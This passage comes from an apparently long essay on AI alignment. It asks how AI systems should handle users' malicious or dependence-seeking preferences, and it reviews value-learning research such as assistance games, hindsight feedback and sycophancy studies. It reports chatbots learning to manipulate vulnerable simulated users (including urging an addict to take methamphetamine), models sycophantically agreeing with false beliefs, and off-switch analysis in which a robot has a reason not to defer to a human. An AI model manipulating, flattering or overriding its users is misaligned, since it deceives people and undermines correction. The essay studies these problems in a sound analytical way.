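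Caligula could accept the first three steps. He values himself as a connoisseur of suffering, and perhaps he also values being a creature that can have such an identity. He would resist the fourth step. Korsgaard points out that when a victim shouts "How would you like it if someone did that to you?", the tormentor can't hear the words as mere noise, and understands that the victim is giving him a reason. Caligula could reply that he understands the victim's reason but has no reason of his own to act on it, just as a chess player can see that her opponent has a reason to take her queen without having any reason to help him do it.

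Even if the argument succeeds, it may not prevent every cruelty. *Reflective deliberation*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, explains that practical identities create obligations because people can't keep an identity while acting against it, and gives the example of a teacher who never turns up to lectures. But the notes also quote Korsgaard's admission that you can "stop being yourself for a bit and still get back home", so a man who valued everyone's humanity might still enjoy one afternoon of revenge.

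Designers who found Korsgaard convincing could count her fourth step as part of good reasoning. An AI would then treat Caligula's failure to value others as an error and correct it, so his reflective preferences would exclude torture. But the designers would have put a disputed moral theory into the definition of "reflective". If they left out the fourth step and had the AI predict what a consistent, well-informed Caligula would want, the AI would predict torture.

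### How much comfort there is in rarity

A practical designer might answer that no one is a perfectly coherent Caligula, who would still want others to suffer after full reflection, and that very few people come close. This is a fairly good answer for an AI that serves everyone at once. Even if one person in a million were like this, that would be about 8,000 people out of eight billion, and everyone else's wishes would normally outweigh theirs. But if each person had an AI that served only them, those 8,000 people could still use theirs to make others suffer.

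A participant in the online discussion *AI alignment with humans but with which humans* agrees that very few people want to torture everyone to death, but points to groups that want humanity to go extinct, such as some radical environmentalists and antinatalists (who think it is wrong to have children). These groups show that a small number of people can hold a considered view whose results nearly everyone else would dread. They are poor examples of cruelty, though, because antinatalists often hold their view because they think life contains too much suffering.

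Rarity is also a fact about people as they are, and reflection could make cruelty either rarer or more common.

### Dai's worry about whole groups

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, thinks the danger lies in ordinary people's morality, not just in rare cases like Caligula. In *Morality Is Scary* (2021), he argues that many alignment researchers picture people as unsure of their values and eager to work them out by careful thought. He thinks this describes few people besides moral philosophers and the researchers themselves. Most people, he argues, get their morality from competing for status in groups that respect those who display the group's virtues.

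Dai takes this account from Will Storr's book *The Status Game*. Storr's evidence includes a study in which only 31 of 11,672 American organ donations were anonymous. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because living donors mostly give to relatives and friends, who would almost certainly know who the donor was. His historical examples are better. Marie Stopes, for instance, was a celebrated campaigner for birth control who was also an antisemite and a eugenicist, and she apparently saw no conflict between her campaign and those views.

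Suppose two families have a blood feud. When someone kills a member of one family, its men must kill a relative of the killer or lose all standing in the village. Telling them that the relative is innocent wouldn't change their minds, because the custom doesn't require him to be guilty. They may think hard about the feud and still conclude that they are honour-bound to kill him. An AI that helped them would then be satisfying preferences they hold on reflection by helping to kill an innocent man.

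Arguing against such customs may even strengthen them. John Stuart Mill observed in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that when people hold an opinion because of strong feeling, losing an argument convinces them that the feeling must have some deeper ground. As long as the feeling lasts, they keep making new arguments to replace the ones that failed. An AI that simulated these people's reflection might report a more sophisticated defence of the feud.

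A commenter replied to Dai that people's real values are largely genetic and already include some concern for others, and that people only pretend to have other values to gain status. The commenter suggested that an AI could at least give each person a private world. Dai answered that this concern for others hasn't stopped people from committing atrocities in the name of morality. He also asked what would prevent someone from filling a private world with simulated enemies to punish or simulated low-status people to lord over. The commenter would forbid copying existing people without their consent but would allow invented underlings, and admitted that this could be bad.

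Other writers expect more agreement. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a discussion of what an AI should aim for, includes the argument that human brains are very similar, that people have already converged a lot on morality under conditions far from those they evolved in, and that groups which still disagree can bargain. The feuding families might drop the feud if they spent a generation among people who saw no point in it. But then their preference on reflection would depend on whom they lived among while reflecting. Wei Dai has since written that the problem probably requires a breakthrough in understanding how to reflect on values correctly, and that the breakthrough must be convincing enough for everyone to accept. He adds that people avoid discussing the role of status because admitting to it doesn't gain them any.

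Dai identifies a possibility but hasn't measured how likely it is. Still, designers can find reason to doubt that reflection would remove the wish to see others suffer by imagining a sincere community that likes to punish people, even if no one in it is a perfectly consistent sadist.

### Wanting to want something

For dependence, it is useful to separate desires to do things from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt does in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt cares most about which desire a person wants to act on. To understand patients better, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug without wanting to give in to it.

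Frankfurt compares two addicts with equally strong cravings. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to stay off the drug, but he takes it anyway. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it began to fade.

An AI's users could differ in the same way. One woman asks the AI what to cook, what to wear and how to apologise to her sister, and every evening she wishes she hadn't. Her reflective preference is fairly clear, because she already sides with one desire against the other. Some of the users who regretted sending messages an AI had written seem to have been like her. A second woman asks the same questions and is glad that she wants to. More reflection along Frankfurt's lines would only confirm that she likes the arrangement.

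Frankfurt holds that the willing addict's will is not free, because his craving is so strong that he would take the drug even if he changed his mind about wanting to. The second woman may likewise be unable to give up the AI, and never find out because she never tries.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it isn't obvious why it should take priority. The first woman may wish she relied less on the AI only because her father despised people who asked for help. If she thought about where that wish came from, she might drop it and go on asking the AI about dinner without guilt. An AI can't assume that the wish to be independent is always deeper than the wish to rely on it.

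### The deferential wife

The deferential wife in Thomas Hill's essay *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973) resembles the contented user. She is devoted to serving her husband, and she is happy. She buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and moves to a new city for his job, giving little weight to the friends she leaves behind. She tends not to form interests and ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She agrees that women's abilities equal men's, but believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family.

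Nothing in Frankfurt's account counts against her, since she wants to be as she is. Hill thinks something is still wrong, because she either doesn't understand her moral rights or doesn't value them as she should. A woman who knew she was entitled to an equal say, took that entitlement seriously and still chose to let her husband pick the city might not be servile. Hill also suggests that some rights may be impossible to give away, so a person who consents to being treated as less than an equal is still wronged.

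His diagnosis rests on the moral premise that everyone has equal standing and ought to recognise their own. If the wife rejects that premise after learning everything and reasoning carefully, her reflective preference is to serve. Anyone who says she is mistaken has to defend equality directly.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect. The wife ranks her interests below her husband's, while an assistant of the kind Russell proposes has no interests of its own. A user who lets it choose her career may think that her interests matter enormously and that its judgment serves them better than her own. Hill's criticism would apply if she came to think her own view of her life needn't count, or if the company behind the AI were steering her for its own benefit. Mill thought husbands had long gained by steering their wives in this way. He wrote in *The Subjection of Women* that the law of his time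 held a wife to less limited obedience than a vassal owed his lord, and he believed men had trained women to obey willingly.

Andrea Westlund's *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2003) offers a test that doesn't rely on Hill's premise. Westlund argues that a person can defer to others and still be autonomous if she is ready to answer for her deference when someone challenges it. A wife passes if she can explain and defend her way of life, but not if she can only repeat what her husband thinks about it. To apply the test to AI, someone could ask a user why she lets the assistant decide, and see whether she answers herself or turns to the assistant for a reply.

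### Mill on selling oneself

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that people should be free to run their own lives, even badly, but he holds that the law is right not to enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. "It is not freedom", he writes, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." His reason is that we leave a person's choices alone out of respect for his liberty, and this choice would end his liberty for good.

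Mill objects to a man selling himself into slavery because the man could never take the decision back. This objection would still apply if he had reflected for years and still wanted to sell himself, and Mill doesn't need to show that he was misinformed or would be unhappy. Mill adds that people should have some chance to withdraw from nearly all agreements, except those about money.

Mill's argument supports a rule against irrevocable arrangements. If a user asks an assistant to make all her decisions from now on and to ignore any later request to stop, the assistant should refuse the second part. The rule doesn't cover a user who can cancel at any time but gradually becomes unable to imagine doing so. She never gives up her right to cancel, so there is no single moment at which Mill's argument applies. Extending the argument to her requires valuing her continuing ability to choose as well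 as her formal right to choose.

### Tax returns and moral judgment

Plenty of delegation, such as letting an AI prepare one's tax returns, raises none of these worries. They arise when a person lets an AI make all her moral judgments, including what she owes her parents, whether to forgive a friend, and which causes deserve her money.

| Feature | Tax returns | All moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
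| Reversibility | She can do next year's return herself or hire someone | She can switch off the AI, but a friendship it told her to end may be over |
| Ability to judge | She can compare her bill with last year's and notice if the tax office objects | She would need the judgment she has stopped using |
| Information | The rules are public, and another expert can check the result | There is no official answer to check against |
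| Alternatives | Other accountants and other software | Friends, relatives or a priest, if she still talks to them |

The second woman is worse off in every row, so the comparison doesn't show which feature matters most, but changing one feature at a time helps. If the first woman forgot how to do her own tax, she would have lost a skill, but she could still tell whether the arrangement was worth keeping. If she signed a lifetime contract with the software company, she would be unable to leave, but she would know it. Suppose the second woman could leave at any time, had full information about how the AI worked and had a dozen wise friends, but could no longer tell good moral advice from bad. She would have no way to decide when to leave, what to make of the information or which friend to believe.

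So the ability to judge seems to matter most, because people need it to use the other three. A person can exercise it less often without losing it. Under the Rule of Saint Benedict, a monk promises obedience to an abbot only after about a year, during which the community reads him the whole rule three times. He gives up many decisions, but he knows what he is agreeing to, has seen the alternative, and can still think the abbot is wrong. Many people would find his life unattractive, but it is hard to argue that he must have failed to reflect.

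### Why endorsement afterwards is poor evidence

A person who depends on an AI may think it over and conclude that she is glad to. She uses her judgment to reach that conclusion, and if dependence has weakened her judgment, her approval may be an effect of the dependence. To trust her approval, an observer has to assume that her judgment is still good, which is part of what her approval was supposed to show.

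A user's endorsement of an arrangement is weaker evidence that it suits her when her judgment is weakened, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the arrangement suits her. If her judgment is sound, she endorses it 90% of the time when it suits her and 30% of the time when it doesn't, so her endorsement raises the observer's estimate to 75%. If her judgment is weakened, she endorses it 95% of the time when it suits her and 90% of the time when it doesn't, so her endorsement raises the estimate only to about 51%.

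Complaints remain more informative than contentment. The user with weakened judgment objects 5% of the time when the arrangement suits her and 10% of the time when it doesn't, so an objection lowers the estimated probability that it suits her from 50% to 33%. An AI trying to detect whether it is harming her should give one complaint far more weight than months of contentment.

A reflective standard could avoid the problem in principle, but somebody has to decide whether idealising the user includes restoring the judgment she has lost. If it doesn't, the idealised user is well informed but still can't judge. If it does, the answer may depend on when the AI asks. Before she became dependent, Railton's advisor might have told her to keep making her own decisions. Five years later, the same advisor might tell her to stay with the AI, knowing how frightening it would be for her to start deciding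 for herself again. Both pieces of advice could be sound, so an AI could make dependence the right choice for her by first making independence too hard.

The opposite mistake is to treat every endorsement by a dependent person as a symptom. Then nothing she says can count in favour of her way of life, and an observer can overrule her whatever the truth is. Khader's warning about adaptive preferences applies here. The observer can avoid this by looking for evidence about her judgment that doesn't come from her opinion of the AI. She could spend a month without it and then say what she prefers, or discuss a stranger's dilemma unaided. Neither check is perfect. A bad first week without the AI might show only that change is unpleasant, and a woman who copes well for a month may still prefer to go back. If she does, her preference deserves much more weight than before.

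### Which cases reflection settles

*The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* calls a person's values under-defined when slightly different ways of idealising them lead to very different results. The feuding family's values may be under-defined in this sense, but Caligula's aren't, because every idealised version of him wants the same thing. The table separates cases that reflection can decide from those where designers have to add their own premise.

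| Case | Result of reflection | Further premise needed |
|---|---|---|
| A man wants his brother to suffer for a theft that never happened | The wish disappears | None |
| A user keeps asking the AI and wishes she didn't | She wants to rely on it less, if that wish survives thinking about its origins | None |
| A woman lets an AI do her tax | She carries on | None |
| The coherent Caligula | He still wants others to suffer | Other people's suffering counts against an action whatever he wants |
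| The feuding family | It depends on how and with whom they reflect | A standard for good reflection, or a rule against harming the innocent |
| A user defers about nearly everything but can still judge | She may well carry on | None, if the AI goes along with her. To refuse, it needs something like Hill's view that people mustn't treat themselves as less than equals |
| A contented user can no longer judge | Nobody can tell from her endorsement | The ability to judge is worth keeping even for someone who doesn't want it, or her earlier preferences outrank her present ones |

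Almost everybody accepts the premise about Caligula, and his victims would insist on it. The premises in the last row are much more controversial, and the person they are meant to help may object to them.

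## How value learning methods try to correct for these preferences

An AI that learns what people want needs a way to recognise when their choices, answers or ratings are mistaken. Researchers have tried having it ask more questions, model people's biases, wait for the consequences of its advice, or look for the reasons behind a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that an AI can't separate preferences from mistakes using behaviour alone, so every method requires someone to decide what counts as a mistake. When people prefer dependence or the suffering of others, that decision largely determines what the AI does.

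### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined the assistance game. The human and the robot both receive the human's reward. This reward depends on θ, which describes what the human wants and which the robot can't see.

The human has a reason to teach the robot, because its help depends on what it learns. In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. If θ is 0.49, she values staples slightly more than paperclips. Two staples would be worth 1.02 to her, but a robot that started with no idea of θ would conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot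 can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. Similarly, a user who wants to keep her writing skills could write a difficult letter herself to show the AI that she values doing so.

As the robot becomes certain of what the human wants, it loses its reason to ask her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares acting immediately with proposing a plan and letting the human stop it. Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her if she wants it and −10 if she doesn't. The last column assumes that she always stops a bad plan but stops a good one by mistake 5% of the time.

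| Robot's confidence that she wants the plan | Value of acting immediately | Value of asking, if she never errs | Value of asking, if she sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of what a human wants has a reason to avoid asking her unless she is perfectly rational. If the robot is only 60% confident, it should ask even if she makes mistakes, but at 99% it should ask only if she doesn't. They think a robot should sometimes refuse to defer, and give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

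Suppose a man tells the robot to ruin his rival's career because he would enjoy the rival's misery. Once he confirms that he means it, the robot has no reason to hold back, because its payoff is his reward. If he later hesitates, a robot that is certain of his wish and knows he makes mistakes has a reason to treat the hesitation as a mistake and carry on. This follows from the papers' definitions, although neither paper discusses malice. Both model a single human, so the rival's wishes matter only as far as the man cares about them.

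The same calculation works against a dependent user. As her judgment becomes less reliable, the robot gains less by asking her, so it has a reason to take over more of her decisions. The definition also keeps θ fixed, so it doesn't account for the robot's help changing what she wants. Designers decide which of her choices are errors when they model how she chooses. Few people would object to designers overruling the toddler, but the dependent user is an adult and might object to being overruled.

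Much of the later work has made assistance games easier to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster method that also works with humans who aren't fully rational. Early experiments had around ten possible goals or fewer, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles a building task with about 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends the theory to a human and an assistant who learn over repeated interactions. These advances help an AI find out what its user wants, so they would also help it serve a cruel user.

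*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games turn facts about how people behave into instructions for how an AI should behave. It also points out that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one. If someone's values can't be ranked on a single scale, an AI can't find a ranking by asking more questions.

### Learning biases along with preferences

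A man sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. An AI that expects only random mistakes would conclude that he probably prefers doughnuts. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) instead uses a model of people who can have false beliefs and overvalue immediate pleasures. The model estimates someone's preferences and biases together from their route. If the man takes a longer route on other days that avoids the shop, the model can infer that he prefers the café and knows he might give in to temptation.

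Some methods require researchers to build the possibility of temptation into the model. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah et al., 2019) tests whether an AI can learn a person's bias from data instead. Both versions of its method still need an assumption. In one, the AI knows the person's goals in some tasks, learns from these how the person plans, and applies this to tasks where the goals are unknown. In the other, the AI starts by assuming that the person is close to rational. In tests with simulated people, learning the bias gave better results than assuming the wrong one, but the approximations needed to learn it reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it.

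Observing choices where researchers already know a person's goals could help distinguish a preference for dependence from habit. Suppose a user lets an AI decide for her on 9 days out of 10. Researchers also give her choices in which nothing is at stake and one option is already selected. If she accepts the preselected option 9 times out of 10, habit alone could explain how often she defers to the AI, so the AI has no evidence that she likes deferring. But this assumes that her habit is as strong when she decides whether to leave her husband as when she picks a screen colour.

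Whether the AI treats malice as a real preference depends on which biases its designers list. Suppose a man longs for revenge when he is angry and recoils from it when he sees blood. If the designers list anger as a bias, the AI will infer that he doesn't really want revenge, but if they list squeamishness instead, it will infer that he does. Observing the man further can't show which list is right.

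### Armstrong's agenda for combining partial preferences

In *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019), Stuart Armstrong builds on the theorem by proposing to construct a utility function from partial preferences, which are the limited comparisons people make in their heads, such as between an evening at home and an evening out with everything else unchanged. The AI would also collect meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. It would put the partial preferences on a common scale, weight them by strength, adjust the weights according to the meta-preferences, and combine the results. Armstrong aims for an adequate result that avoids disaster, and doesn't claim that there is a single correct one.

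Suppose a user's wish to let the AI decide has a weight of 5, and her wish to decide for herself has a weight of 3. She also wishes she were less inclined to defer. If this meta-preference halves the weight on deferring to 2.5, her wish to decide for herself becomes the stronger one. If it removes only a third of the weight, leaving about 3.3, her wish to defer is still stronger. The AI can tell from her meta-preference which weight to reduce, but someone has to decide how much influence meta-preferences have.

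Armstrong's method would give less weight to a man's wish for his rival to suffer if he were ashamed of it, but more weight if he were proud of his cruelty. Armstrong could add a rule to prevent the second result, but that rule wouldn't come from the man's preferences.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this criticism more broadly, arguing that methods which correct preferences, including those that use meta-preferences, depend on outside judgments about authenticity and a good life. Armstrong accepts some of this, since he expects designers to make choices where a person's meta-preferences don't determine an answer. His research agenda includes no experiment showing how often designers would have to do so.

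### Feedback after the consequences

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on immediate ratings from users simulated by another language model. When only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, a chatbot learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. The chatbot encouraged one simulated user, a recovering addict who was struggling at work, to take methamphetamine. Using another model to filter the training data helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

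Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove the reward for misleading people. When someone rates advice immediately, the rating depends on what they expect to happen, and the AI can raise their expectations. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS, shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. In the main experiment, training had four steps:

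1. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see.
2. The customer buys one of them or none.
3. Another language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K.
4. The simulated customer compares two such experiences, and the developers train the chatbot on the comparisons.

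The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't get a better rating by making the outcome look better than it was.

Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons for training, then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with 200 people. One version had learned from immediate ratings and the other from hindsight ratings. Participants received a product requirement, questioned a chatbot, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and returns counted as regret.

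| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

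The researchers defined "true utility" themselves. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so spending $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. Most people would accept this measure for a participant told to buy an 8K television, but no similar formula exists for whether someone should let an AI choose her friends.

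RLHS comes closest to addressing the dependence case, because losing a skill is a delayed consequence of using an AI. But the simulation has to include that consequence. The junior lawyer will probably be pleased if it shows only that her client liked the AI's letter, but she may not be if it also shows her struggling to write without help two years later. The designer decides how far ahead the simulation runs and what it shows. If it runs until she is contentedly dependent, her future self may approve of the AI's help.

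Hindsight feedback, in which people rate advice after seeing its simulated results, could make matters worse when they want to hurt someone. A man who asks for help in hurting a rival might rate the advice poorly if the simulation showed him going to prison, or if seeing the rival's pain made him regret his request. If he enjoyed seeing that pain, he would give a high rating, and training would reinforce the harmful advice.

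### Reducing sycophancy during training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training against a reward model makes an AI more sycophantic when agreement with a user's false belief tends to go with high reward. To measure how often this happens, they used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the AI's correct one. For each, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting for high reward increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

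The size of the effect depends on the gap in scores. Suppose an AI agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. If training multiplies the odds of an answer by e for each extra point, the AI will then agree about 40% of the time. Subtracting one point from the score of every agreeing answer would keep the figure at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a penalty prevents the increase while changing the rest of the AI's behaviour as little as possible. They didn't test their version, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

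The penalty for agreeing with the user applies only when the user's belief is false, so someone has to decide whether it is. This is easy if the user thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, but if he thinks he was right to stop speaking to his sister, the developers need a moral judgment about the quarrel before they can apply the penalty.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. If so, developers could reduce sycophancy by using independent raters instead of users' thumbs-up votes.

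Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers. By the end of that stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. When developers later trained one model on tasks with checkable answers, the share of its answers that echoed the user's opinions rose far more, from 82% to 94%.

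The two papers are compatible, because a reward model that favours agreement on some questions and correction on others may have little effect on the average. The open models are small, and the results are weak evidence about what happens when a company trains on ratings from its own users. But they shift some responsibility from users to developers, because Yang and colleagues found that the datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy were all sets of example answers, which developers choose.

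Several methods have reduced sycophancy in experiments. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) replaced a single reward with separate rewards for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the evidence provided, keeping a consistent position, not simply agreeing, and being factually correct. This reduced sycophancy in all five models they trained, by up to 17 points on a test in which users hint at the answer they expect. Sycophancy also fell under kinds of pressure not included in training.

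*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that neither removing suspicious training examples nor penalising individual answers stopped sycophancy from rising during preference training. Very few examples looked sycophantic on their own, so the model may have learned the tendency from the data as a whole. Sycophancy stopped rising when the model was penalised during training for relying on the pattern in its internal activity that represents sycophancy. The model kept the other benefits of preference training.

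These results are encouraging for factual honesty. But a chatbot can correct every false belief its users hold and avoid flattering them, yet still make all their decisions or help them hurt a rival.

### Asking for the values behind a choice

Ordinary ratings record which answer someone prefers but not why, and developers have to combine the ratings of people who disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual training method treats disagreement as noise. In an idealised setting, the method ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative, which is the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule.

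The way developers prepare people's ratings for training can determine whether an AI helps someone act on malice. Suppose 100 people rate three answers to a man who wants revenge. The AI could refuse, help him humiliate his rival, or help him injure the rival. Fifty-one people prefer refusal to humiliation and humiliation to injury. The other 49 prefer humiliation to injury and injury to refusal. Refusal beats each alternative by 51 to 49, so its average share is 51%. Humiliation gets 49% against refusal and 100% against injury, an average of 74.5%, so it receives the highest reward if rewards follow average share. Many developers first replace the individual ratings of each pair with the majority's choice, and refusal would then win.

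Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, proposed asking people for the reasons behind their choices. A participant says how a chatbot should answer a difficult question. Another chatbot interviews them about what they would pay attention to when making such a choice, then summarises their answers as a value. Participants then read about someone who moved from one value to another and vote on whether that person became wiser. These votes link the values in a moral graph, and an AI can follow the values that participants consider wisest for the situation.

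The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, using three divisive questions, including one about abortion. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and about as many thought the final graph was fair even if it didn't put their own value first. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest in the graph, even though no one had labelled those people as experts.

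An interview might help a vengeful man discover that he mainly wants an apology, which an AI could help him seek without hurting anyone. It might also help a dependent user see that she asks for advice because she fears blame. The trial tested neither case. The researchers' definition of a value determines which answers enter the graph, and participants' ideas of wisdom determine which answers rank highest. In a village that admires blood feuds, people might vote that a man became wiser when he learned to put honour before mercy.

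*Full-Stack Alignment*, which shares three authors with the moral graph paper, develops the idea into "thick models of value". Edelman and colleagues want an AI to represent why people care about something, so that it can distinguish a lasting value from an addiction, a passing fashion or the result of manipulation. An assistant might learn, for example, that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life. The researchers compare their approach to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says.

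The comparison makes the limits seem more neutral than they are. Edelman and colleagues want to recognise what "most people would recognize as legitimate values", such as love and responsibility. A contented user might insist that she values being looked after, and designers would have to decide whether to believe her or treat her desire as an addiction. The approach at least makes that decision visible. Edelman and colleagues describe existing work on thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

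### Rewards for wellbeing and autonomy

Developers could also reward an AI for what happens to its users. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want every major chatbot provider to offer at least one optional mode that aims to improve users' long-term wellbeing. They would measure outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals over weeks or longer. Users would choose whether the AI acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks with them, or a coach who challenges them. The AI would have to explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it.

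Training on such outcomes is difficult because they arrive late and have many causes. If a user has 300 conversations with an AI in a year and then reports that she regrets relying on it, developers have only one report to cover all 300, and her regret may have more to do with a divorce that year. Thumbs-up votes could give developers a score for each conversation, so they are strongly tempted to use those instead. Anderson and colleagues propose this kind of training but don't report having trained a model with it.

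Sharma and colleagues want reward models to score answers directly on whether they empower users, because the standard reward model they tested did little to discourage disempowering answers. They also found that disempowering patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in the conversations users rated, although they can't tell whether the AI, its users or the mix of people leaving ratings had changed. They suggest that an AI could check in with users periodically, as friends do, but warn against putting autonomy first when someone is in immediate danger, because encouraging a suicidal user to work things out alone could delay help.

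Developers have to measure dependence before they can reward independence. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looks for reliance on AI companions that becomes "increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive, or autonomy-reducing", and separates this pattern from any harm that follows. This distinction is useful because someone can talk to a companion every night without losing her friends. But calling reliance "compulsive" is already a judgment, and a user who prefers her AI to other people would count as exclusive. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes measuring reliance over several turns of conversation, having AI systems show how uncertain they are, and adding friction before critical decisions, though designers would have to choose which decisions are critical.

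The most direct test of autonomy is HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon and colleagues released in 2025. It checks whether assistants ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating users' values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning and maintain social boundaries. Language models help write the test conversations and grade the answers. The tested assistants generally gave low to moderate support for users' agency, and more capable models weren't consistently better. Anthropic's models did best overall but were the worst at avoiding value manipulation, so an overall score can hide a serious weakness.

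The benchmark measures an assistant's behavior, not its effects on users. An assistant can earn points for encouraging a user to learn even if she ignores the encouragement and copies the answer. An AI trained on such scores might also learn to add respectful-sounding phrases while giving the same instructions as before. Such phrases sometimes misled the judge in Sharma and colleagues' experiment.

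None of these measures is designed to correct for malicious preferences, although Anderson and colleagues would add constraints against harming other people. These constraints work like a preference filter because they limit what the AI does for its user, even if refusing makes the user less happy.

A user who is content to be dependent has no reason to turn on an optional mode. Developers could turn it on by default and let her switch it off, which would help people who drift into dependence without choosing it. If she switches it off, developers can accept her choice or make the mode compulsory. Anderson and colleagues reject compulsion as paternalistic, so their proposal would leave her dependent.

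## Basing the objective on interests, roles or agreement instead

Value learning can correct an AI's mistakes about what someone wants, but the AI still aims to satisfy those wants. Designers could instead have it pursue what is good for the person, meet the standards of a role, or follow principles that people with different values could all accept. The AI would still have to learn people's preferences, since nobody can help a person well while ignoring their tastes, but it would treat those preferences as information about how to help.

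### What is good for the person

A person's interests, in Gabriel's sense, are what is objectively best for them, whether or not they want it. The case for aiming at interests is that people usually want things because they think those things are good. The junior lawyer wants to write difficult letters herself because she thinks the skill is worth having. If she is right, the skill is still worth having when she stops wanting it. Friends also care about what is good for each other, not only what each other wants. Someone whose friend has lost touch with everyone she knew will still feel sorry for her after hearing that she no longer minds.

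Whether contented dependence on an AI is in a user's interests depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, so if relying on the AI keeps her happy, she is doing well. Objective-list theorists think that several things are good for people, such as friendship, knowledge and running one's own life, so they would say that she has lost something however happy she is. An objective list therefore supplies the premise, which reflection couldn't, that the ability to judge is worth keeping even for someone who no longer wants it. But people disagree about what belongs on the list, and a monk, for example, might include obedience.

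An AI could treat the ability to run one's own life as Nussbaum treats capabilities, keeping it available to the user and otherwise doing as she asks. But the user may lose her judgment if she never exercises it, unlike her right to vote, so the AI would have to make her use her judgment now and then.

The same theories also differ on malice. A hedonist has to count a man's enjoyment of his rival's pain as good for the man. An objective-list theorist can leave cruel pleasures off the list, or hold that cruelty is bad for the person who enjoys it. Even then, an AI that cared only about its user's interests would spare the rival only for the user's sake, and might hurt the rival if that would get the user promoted.

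An AI could weigh everyone's interests instead of their preferences. But if it measures interests by adding up pleasure, a large enough crowd of cruel spectators still outweighs the victim. Leaving cruel pleasures off the list of what counts as an interest prevents this only when the spectators enjoy the pain itself. If they just enjoy the show, their pleasure still counts.

Designers would also have to measure wellbeing. The easiest way is to ask people how satisfied they are, and a contented, dependent user would rate the AI highly.

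### The standards of a good assistant

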